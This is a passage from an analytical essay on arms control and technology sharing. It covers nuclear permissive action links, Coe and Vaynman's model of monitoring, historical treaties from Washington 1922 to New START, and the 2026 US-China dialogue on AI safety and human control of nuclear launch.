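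Describing the devices could help a good deal because they were simple. Some of the locks Wiesner described were mechanical combination locks that covered the socket for an arming plug. An engineer who understood the purpose of such a lock could design one without seeing the American version. Sharing only descriptions also avoided most of the usual obstacles to an agreement. The Soviet Union did not have to promise anything, admit inspectors or acknowledge that its own controls were weak, and the Americans revealed little about how their warheads worked.

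What the Soviet Union did with the information is less clear. American officials raised PALs again in 1971 and found the Soviets uninterested. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, later wrote that the Soviets had relied on people watching other people, though Anatoli Gribkov, a Soviet general, implied in his memoirs that some technical controls existed. The episode is good evidence that the United States was willing to share, but it only weakly suggests that sharing made Soviet weapons safer.

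### Why later devices were harder to share

Later, much more elaborate PALs accepted codes of up to 12 digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Designers also buried the lock deep inside the warhead and surrounded the critical parts with a protective skin, so that anyone who broke through would ruin the weapon.

Ding argues that such devices have to be transferred differently. Because they are part of the weapon, an engineer has to know how the lock will affect the rest of it, including whether the weapon will still work when its owner wants it to. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and find it hard to write down, so a speech cannot convey it. Engineers from both countries have to work together over a long period, and each side must trust the other not to use the conversations to learn about its warheads. On this account,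 the United States could share complex devices with Russia because the two countries' weapons scientists had built that trust, but could not share them with China or Pakistan because no such trust existed.

American and Soviet weapons scientists worked together in 1988 on measuring nuclear tests, and after the Soviet collapse their laboratories began direct exchanges. In 1994 the American and Russian governments signed an agreement on sharing information about warhead safety and security. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, took part in exchanges with both Russia and China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he recalls that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China "would clearly have more to learn."

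### How a lock could help a rival

The most serious objection to sharing was that a country with safer weapons might take more risks with them. The American armed forces had resisted PALs, and accepted them partly because locks let them disperse their weapons in a crisis and still control their use. Dispersal made the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, reports that American policymakers feared better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall danger.

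Arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose a country keeps 10 weapons ready to fire, each with a one in 1,000 chance of unauthorised use in a year, for a total risk of about 1 per cent. A lock that cuts the chance per weapon to one in 10,000 reduces the total to about 0.1 per cent. But if the country then readies 100 weapons, the risk returns to about 1 per cent, and with more than 100 it is higher than before. If the country readies only 50, the risk of unauthorised use is half what it was before the lock, but its neighbour faces five times as many weapons ready for deliberate use. A relative-gains fear can therefore persist even when a device makes unauthorised use less likely.

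Some also objected that a rival who learned how American locks worked might learn to defeat them. This seems less persuasive, because the rival would first have to capture an American weapon, and designers meant the later PALs to resist even an expert with a full set of drawings. The greater risk was probably that discussing locks would reveal something about the warheads around them.

Recipients, too, worried that an American device might contain a hidden means of access that would let Washington disable their weapons in a war. A country can avoid that danger by building its own device, but then it needs more instruction, so the other side has to reveal more.

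### How the exchanges with China ended

China had asked for help with PALs years before the period Ding studies. Hecker recounts that Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen in the early 1980s and brought the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the NPT did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

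By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues believed that China had designed its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on strict procedures to keep them safe. The weapons did not appear to be "one-point safe", so an accidental detonation at one point in the conventional explosive might cause a significant nuclear explosion. When Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory that October, his hosts expressed particular interest in working together on weapon safety. But most officials in Washington were worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the first exchanges to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised them.

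The Los Alamos scientists accepted the limits because they hoped successful work on less sensitive subjects would build enough trust to discuss weapon safety later. This resembles the process Ding describes. The two sides began joint projects in 1997, and in June 1998 they demonstrated a system for protecting nuclear materials at a civilian institute in Beijing.

Meanwhile, a U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox was investigating whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. It widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories after a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. The Cox report concluded in 1999 that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. Press reports then linked the losses to Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen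 Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

The exchanges between the weapons laboratories stopped. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and China broke off all dealings with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. Hecker, who had championed the exchanges, considers the report's effect a serious mistake. But the fear behind it had some basis. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and had probably used it to speed up its own designs. The panel also advised the government to assess the value of scientific contacts for safety and nonproliferation, but Hecker says Washington ignored this advice.

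Chinese and American officials tried to restart the laboratory programme in 2004. General Qian Shaojun, who then ran Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear security agency, could get his government to agree that the cooperation had been legal, but not that the United States had benefited. The programme never resumed, although American laboratories did work with Chinese civilian institutes, including on security for the 2008 Beijing Olympics.

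Unofficial contacts have kept some of the relationships alive. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts worked together from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as protection against terrorism. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, helped host another meeting of experts near Beijing, though NTI (2026) acknowledges that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

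China had a partner in Russia even though the United States refused to help. Hecker's team suspected by 1994 that Russia had already given China some assistance with PALs. He has since found evidence in Russian sources that Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the early 1990s and were still holding them in 2020. The exchanges dealt mainly with weapons science, and he found little sign of work on safety or security. The United States had withheld its knowledge, but it had also lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons programme.

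### Trust, politics and law

The general state of relations does not explain the four cases well. The United States told the Soviet Union about PALs during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, and it kept withholding complex devices from Pakistan after the two countries became partners against al-Qaeda. Good relations did not revive the Chinese laboratory programme either. In 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell called relations with China the best since President Nixon's first visit, but the two sides could not agree on a letter.

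Legal obstacles explain Washington's refusal to share with Pakistan better than its refusal to share with China. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and Pakistan counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty despite its 1998 tests. But China, like Russia, is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so the treaty alone cannot explain why Washington shared complex devices with Russia and withheld them from China. Officials may have used the law to justify refusing something they already thought unwise.

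Political risk is a stronger rival to Ding's explanation. After the Cox report, any official who proposed helping China with its warheads would have risked an attack from Congress. Ding can reply that the United States had withheld PALs from China for years before the report, and that a lack of trust between engineers explains that earlier period. But politics had affected that trust too. In 1994, scientists on both sides wanted to discuss weapon safety, but American officials decided that the scientists should start with another topic. Trust between engineers may be necessary for sharing complex devices, but governments control how much trust engineers can build.

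RAND attributes the failures with China and Pakistan partly to a lack of earlier engagement. But Chinese scientists had visited Los Alamos since 1978, and an American group toured several Chinese weapons sites in 1990. Contact with Russia led to a warhead safety agreement only two years after Hecker's first visit to its weapons laboratories. What the scientists discussed, and how freely, must have mattered more than how long they had known each other.

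A relative-gains explanation also fits the comparison between Russia and China. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, the United States 1,054, and China about 45. Russian designers already knew most of what they might accidentally learn from a conversation about locks, so the Americans could give away little of military value. Chinese designers could have learned much more. On this reading, American and Russian engineers trusted each other partly because neither side had much to fear from the other's gains. The problem was also more urgent in Russia, where American officials feared that political and economic turmoil would leave weapons and materials unguarded.

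Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Only one involves the successful transfer of complex devices, and it happened in the unusual years after the Soviet collapse. The only basic devices in the comparison were shared with the Soviet Union, so there is no case of a government refusing to share something simple. The United States is the supplier in all four. The cases do show that hostility alone does not always prevent a state from making its enemy's weapons safer. They also give good reason to think that a safety measure is easier to share when its owner can explain it without revealing details of the system it protects.

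### A permissive action link for AI

American officials and advisers have looked to this history for a way to cooperate with China on AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, discussed the dangers of military AI in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. Ding cites the commission's recommendation that the United States share safety technology. In this sense, a "permissive action link for AI" is any technique, not only a coded lock on a model, that would make a rival's AI less likely to cause a disaster and that the United States could share without giving up a significant advantage.

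Such a technique would have to prevent accidents or misuse that could harm other countries, or the country sharing it would gain little. It would also have to improve safety much more than capability, a balance that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats as the key to technical talks between the two countries. Ding's cases suggest that the best candidates are simple enough to explain in a public paper, so that a rival's engineers could apply them without help and neither side would have to show the other its models. A recipient that builds and inspects the safeguard itself has less reason to suspect that it gives the sharing country hidden access. The safeguard should also keep working when an attacker knows its design.

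AI safety techniques that wouldn't make the recipient bolder are harder to find. A nuclear weapon is a powerful deterrent even without a lock, and adding one does not increase its yield. An AI system is much less useful if its owner cannot control it, so better control adds military and commercial value. RAND warns that China would be more likely to use AI in critical military roles if the technology were more trustworthy, and might do so while the systems were still unreliable. RAND therefore considers cooperation on risk management and incident reporting safer than sharing technical methods.

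The two countries also lack an obvious equivalent of the nuclear laboratories. Hecker and his Chinese counterparts worked for institutions that designed their countries' weapons and reported to their governments, while private companies build most advanced AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government yet has a structure that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security. A technique that anyone can learn from a published paper could spread without such a structure, but one that depends on tacit knowledge would need people on both sides with the skill and permission to exchange it.

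## Why treaties limiting weapons are rare

A lock makes a nuclear weapon safer without weakening it, but a treaty that limits weapons requires each side to give up some of its strength. Each side therefore has a more direct reason to ask who will come out ahead. States have mostly armed without agreed limits, even though rivals could both benefit from such treaties. An arms race often leaves them about as strong relative to each other as before, but poorer. World military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of global output.

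Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that treaties limiting weapons are rare because they are hard to monitor safely. Other scholars had blamed the fear of cheating. An honest state can ease that fear by admitting inspectors, but an inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating without endangering the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off, and argue that often no level of monitoring meets both needs.

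### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman model a dispute between two states. The arming state could secretly build weapons that would improve its position. The monitoring state could respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, all of which the model treats as costly conflict. Under an arms control deal, the arming state agrees not to build the weapons, and the monitoring state rewards it with a better settlement of the dispute. If the monitoring state relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible when:

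δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next period compared with the present one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not succeeded | 0.1 |
| S | Total that the two states gain by keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse | 2 |
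| k | Cost of one attempt to arm (unrelated to Grieco's k, the sensitivity to gaps) | 0.1 |
| W − V | What the arming state could expect once it had the weapons (W), minus what it would get if the deal collapsed before then (V) | 5 |

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected benefit of an attempt to arm minus its cost. The left side is the cheater's expected loss. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer, and the cheater loses it if the attempt becomes known. That happens if the attempt succeeds, because in the model new weapons become known at once, or if it fails and the monitoring state detects it.

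With the values in the table, the left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 2 = 0.34 and the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.35, so the deal narrowly fails. If better spying raised τ to 0.5 and the other values stayed the same, the left side would rise to 0.99 and the deal would be safe. Monitoring does not have to be perfect, since a detection chance of about 10.5 per cent would be enough here.

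A state that can arm quickly needs closer monitoring. If λ were 0.2, the left side would be 0.50 and the right side 0.80, and the deal would require a detection chance of at least 31 per cent. The monitoring required also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power much more under the ban.

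### What inspectors add and what they learn

Inspections make cheating more likely to be detected. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two states could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

In practice inspectors do learn other things, so the deal must also meet a second condition. Let M stand for what the monitoring state could get from a conflict after using the inspections to study its opponent:

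1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the total present and future value of everything in dispute, with one period's value set to 1. At δ = 0.9 it is 10. The left side is the sum of what each state could get by abandoning the deal after the current period's settlement. The monitoring state could exploit what it had learned, and the arming state could expel the inspectors and start building weapons. If the left side is larger, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

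Suppose a conflict without inspections would be worth 7.5 to the monitoring state and 0.5 to the arming state, and the new weapons would raise the arming state's figure to 5.5. These numbers fit the earlier example, since S is 10 − 7.5 − 0.5 = 2 and W − V is 5. If inspections raised the monitoring state's figure from 7.5 to 8, the left side would be 9.0 and this condition would hold. If they raised it to 9.5, the left side would be 10.35 and no deal would be possible.

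How much inspectors learn depends on what is near the things they check. Countries produce nuclear material slowly, in a few large plants. They could turn that material into bombs at many military bases and disguise the work as tests of ordinary explosives. A ban on making bombs would therefore expose far more secrets to inspectors than a ban on producing the material. A closed society also has more to lose from inspections than one where a free press already reports on military affairs.

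### Iraq after 1991

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three periods, starting with Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States had good reason not to rely on its own intelligence, since Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work and some of it came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

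Inspectors could have settled the question, but the United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

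Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors is strong, but their conclusion also assumes that the United States would have left him in power once it was sure he had no weapons. If American leaders wanted him gone anyway, even perfect monitoring might not have saved the deal.

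### Counting battleships

After the First World War, the great powers discussed limits on armies, air forces and navies, but agreed only on navies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number and size of battleships. It did not provide for inspections, because governments thought they didn't need them. Battleships were enormous, took years to build and usually stood in open shipyards where spies could watch them. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, but expected to notice any that mattered. The Washington treaty and its successor, signed in London in 1930, held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

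The treaty also gave the United States a 10-to-6 advantage over Japan in battleship tonnage, as Maurer (2018) notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. A ratio allows two navies to shrink without changing their relative strength. Japan still had to accept the smaller fleet, but in return the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home. Each side could therefore regard itself as ahead in the waters it cared about most.

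Armies and air forces were much harder to monitor. Countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. The victors had monitored such limits in defeated Germany, but only with intrusive inspections. Britain refused to accept such inspections itself. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want anyone to see the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials worried that inspections would show Japan how weak their defences were in the Philippines.

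The American worry was a clear relative-gains fear, because a likely enemy would have learned something useful. Britain's was less clearly about relative gains, because secrecy protected its standing with a friend as well as its safety from enemies. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and officials feared that inspections would show the French how little that promise was worth.

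Another explanation for the pattern is that governments limited the weapons they considered most offensive. Maurer thinks the limits on battleships and bases were meant partly to make attacks in the Pacific harder. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, however, Coe and Vaynman report finding little sign in the British and American records that states chose which weapons to limit on this basis. Each country tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

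### Satellites and missile factories

The superpowers recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide its weapons, but would also expose more American secrets. A Soviet disarmament proposal in 1959 described the same difficulty. For decades the United States usually asked for inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that their own government would have considered unsafe, because they were confident the Soviet Union would refuse.

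In 1964 the United States proposed freezing American and Soviet stocks of missiles, bombers and missile defences. The proposal called for extensive inspections, and the talks failed. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers and relied on satellites for monitoring. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites. Photographs from orbit could show silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the agreement covered launchers.

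Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, think a change in the rockets mattered more. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear missiles, so even a clear photograph might not distinguish the two. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in hardened silos and launched its much larger space rockets from well-known sites.

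A third explanation is relative gains. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, but it had roughly caught up by 1972. All three changes happened within a few years, so we cannot tell from these two cases which mattered most. Better monitoring may have made SALT I possible only because the Soviet Union no longer had to accept an inferior position.

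The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is better evidence for the trade-off. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many were carried on mobile launchers that could be hidden from satellites, so verifying the ban required inspectors. The United States first asked for inspections anywhere, at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit sensitive American factories. Some mocked the idea as the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal plant to inspection.

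The hardest case was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, and opening the canisters would have revealed the SS-25's design. American engineers developed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could tell the missiles apart by measuring one section and revealed little else. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that its generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and disorganisation. Even after agreeing on which missiles to destroy, the two sides haggled over access until the last weeks of the talks.

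A researcher using such cases could call the trade-off mild whenever a treaty succeeds and severe whenever one fails. Coe and Vaynman reduce this risk by citing records of what officials thought during the talks. Anyone can also identify the sensor as a change without knowing whether the talks succeeded. But Mikhail Gorbachev's wider wish to end the arms race changed at about the same time, and it may have made Soviet leaders more willing to regard inspections as harmless.

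### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies on two dimensions to find out which kinds are hardest to limit. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends on what the technology looks like, how countries develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky because it brings inspectors close to many unrelated secrets.

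Some technologies changed over time, so the comparison has 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since about 1970. Few obstacles to a treaty. | 16 cases, including warships and tanks. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see. |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States need close inspections but can often accept them. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Treaties almost always fail. |

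Nuclear technology shows why it matters how closely a technology is tied to other industries and the military. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so outsiders cannot judge its purpose without going inside. But these plants are usually isolated from other industries and military bases, so inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Many governments have therefore accepted international nuclear inspections.

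Military work in modern biotechnology is also easy to disguise, because the organisms are microscopic and many have peaceful uses. It is less isolated from civilian work, because the equipment is common in medicine and industry. Governments nonetheless agreed in 1972 on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

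Even after the programme came to light, the United States opposed routine inspections. It had strong evidence that its rival had cheated, but still thought that letting inspectors into its own laboratories would be worse. Coe and Vaynman cite a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who conclude that the United States mainly wanted to protect its own work on defences against biological attack.

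Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because its verification was so weak. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why states signed it. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by joining and could hope that others would follow. A treaty that nobody can verify may still be worth having for a state that would keep its terms anyway, but it offers much less protection to a state that gives up something valuable.

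Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to limit. Military and civilian systems may differ only in code that outsiders cannot see, and both armies and businesses are finding many uses for AI. The forecast is less certain for the data centres that train AI models, because these are large physical sites. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to restrict how they use such technologies than who has them. Others can often observe a harmful act without inspecting the system behind it, but only after the harm has been done.

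### Treaties as a way to get ahead

Maurer argues that states have always used arms control partly to gain an advantage over their rivals. His main example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. In 1969 the Nixon administration planned Safeguard, a defensive system with 12 sites. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American technology would eventually outclass anything the Soviets could build. But Congress was hostile, and funding for the first part of Safeguard survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

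Laird and Packard then began to support strict limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress was willing to fund in the United States. When the Senate later seemed ready to pay for more sites, the Defense Department pressed for four American sites and one Soviet site. The final treaty allowed each country two, later reduced to one. It also permitted research and some testing, and let either country withdraw, as the United States did in 2002.

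Other American officials supported the treaty because they thought missile defences would make war more likely by encouraging each side to build more missiles and to strike first in a crisis. The treaty satisfied both groups because one wanted immediate limits and the other wanted freedom to compete later. The wish for a relative gain can therefore help produce an agreement if each government expects to benefit in a different way or at a different time.

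Trachtenberg (2025), a former US defence official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the Soviet Union used treaties to slow American technology while cheating on its own obligations. He notes that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came after the ABM Treaty. He says Russia and China now want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, so no meaningful limit could suit all three.

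The build-up shows that the treaty did not restrain Soviet missiles as American officials had hoped, but it does not show that the treaty caused the build-up. Soviet cheating did not end cooperation. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was violating the ABM Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and that the Soviet Union dealt with the violation only in 1989. Trachtenberg is right that rivals look for advantages in arms control. Laird and Packard did too, but both governments still kept the resulting treaty in force for three decades.

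### Which fear stops a treaty

Coe and Vaynman's argument helps to separate the fear of cheating from the fear of relative gains. In their model, the fear of cheating creates a need for inspections but cannot prevent a deal by itself, because inspections can always remove that fear. A deal fails when a state refuses inspectors because it fears how its rival would use what they learn. That is a kind of relative-gains fear, because it can remain even if both sides honour the limits on weapons.

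The CIA abused inspectors' access in Iraq by using inspections to contact plotters, so Saddam feared cheating as well as what honest inspections would reveal. Even so, much of what inspectors learn, such as the layout of a missile factory, comes from doing their job properly.

The model also leaves out a second source of relative-gains fear. In the model, the two states can divide the benefits of a deal however they like, so a state that dislikes its share can always receive more. In actual talks, the limits themselves may leave one country behind, as the 1964 freeze would have done, and its rival may have nothing to offer to make up for it.

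Hard bargaining can also delay a treaty. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that governments avoid seeming too eager for talks because the other side might demand more. For example, Russia might hold back from nuclear talks to win concessions over Ukraine. In Fearon's terms, that would usually be a bargaining problem.

Imagining a perfect monitor, one that reports every violation and reveals nothing else, helps tell these obstacles apart. If both sides would sign a treaty with such a monitor, the obstacle was the trade-off between detecting violations and exposing other secrets. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory came close to being such a monitor, and a treaty followed. If one side would still refuse, it objects to the limits or to what it would have to give up. A perfect monitor would probably not have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept the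 1964 freeze.

### After New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That week, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) observed that the two countries had no limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. It also mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked.

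Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same, but little came of it. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant published six months after the treaty expired, Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, and the two sides were no longer talking. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a Russian state media report, quoted a Russian envoy as saying that the United States was ready to put stored warheads back into service. Russia has an obvious interest in blaming the Americans. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported that the Kremlin said in September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

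In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and did not commit to cutting their arsenals. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

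Monitoring does not seem to be the main obstacle here, although American suspicion of Russian cheating reduces support in Washington for any new treaty. The American demand to include China fits the worry that two countries that limit themselves will lose ground to a third. China objects to the limits themselves, because a freeze would keep it permanently behind even if monitoring were perfect. The Washington Naval Treaty suggests that a weaker power may accept a lower limit if it gets something valuable in return, as Japan did over the Pacific bases. Japan later abandoned the naval limits, so such a bargain may last only as long as the weaker power is content with its position.

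## Human control of military AI and channels for reporting incidents

China will not accept limits on its nuclear forces while they are so much smaller than the American ones, but it has agreed with the United States that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting, in a single sentence that did not define control or provide for verification.

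In 2026 the two countries added a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about accidents. According to the American side, they also reached an understanding about conventional war. None of these steps requires either country to build a weaker AI system, so they should raise less relative-gains fear than most other measures. It is much less certain that they would still raise so little fear if they restrained armed forces in battle.

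### What the two governments have published

Fudan University traces official US-Chinese talks on AI to a meeting between Biden and Xi near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials then met in Geneva in May 2024. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said he and Xi had agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

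Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and to have a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that China's text uses "AI" and the American text uses "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers usually reserve that term for systems far more capable than people, but Trump prefers it for AI in general. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference could matter if an ordinary targeting program failed, because one government could say that the failure was not an "SI incident" and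 that it had no duty to report it.

China's text said the next round of the dialogue would be in November, and the American text said "by November". In October a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the officials would meet and how senior they would be, and she referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the round as planned for November, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay on what the two countries should discuss next. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the meeting took place. Officials may have met privately, and Trump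 and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is no good public evidence that the planned round happened.

The understanding about conventional war came out of the Shenzhen meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview the next day, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's words are consistent with Bessent's description but do not confirm it.

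Bessent also described the understanding in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". The widest reading would require a person to approve each shot from a ship's defensive gun, while the narrowest would let a general order an offensive and then leave machines to choose every target.

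### Why a rule on nuclear launch costs little

Political leaders want to control their own nuclear weapons whatever their rivals do. President Kennedy put locks on American weapons in Europe for this reason, long before a computer could have made the decision to use them. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States therefore gave up little in the Lima statement, which matched what it already intended to do. China's leadership keeps its nuclear forces under very centralised control, so it probably gave up just as little.

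Each country also benefits if the other follows the rule. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more and correctly reported a false alarm. The Americans were safer, and lost nothing, because the Soviets had a person assess the computer's warnings before alerting their leaders.

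Automatic launch could save a few minutes, but those minutes matter little to a country whose forces can survive an attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China. If enough of a country's submarines or mobile launchers would survive, its government can wait for the missiles to land before deciding what to do. Mearsheimer conceded that survivable forces reduce the fear of relative gains, and they also make automatic launch less valuable.

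This argument is weaker for a government that expects an attack to kill its leaders before they can give an order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders to its missiles if Moscow was destroyed. By most accounts, the designers left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. They had a strong motive to automate the whole process and chose not to, which suggests that even a frightened state would give up little by accepting a rule against full automation. But China has a smaller arsenal than the United States and may worry more about a surprise attack. If American AI became good at finding submarines and mobile launchers, China would have more reason to rely on launching quickly.

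A rule that keeps humans in control of launch orders is worthwhile even if neither government can inspect the other, because each has its own reasons to keep it. However, a president who has ten minutes to decide, and whose only information comes from an AI system, is formally in control but may do whatever the system recommends. A stricter rule would also have to cover the warning systems. Governments would find that harder to accept, because checking compliance would expose the computers they most want to keep secret.

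### Why speed matters more in conventional war

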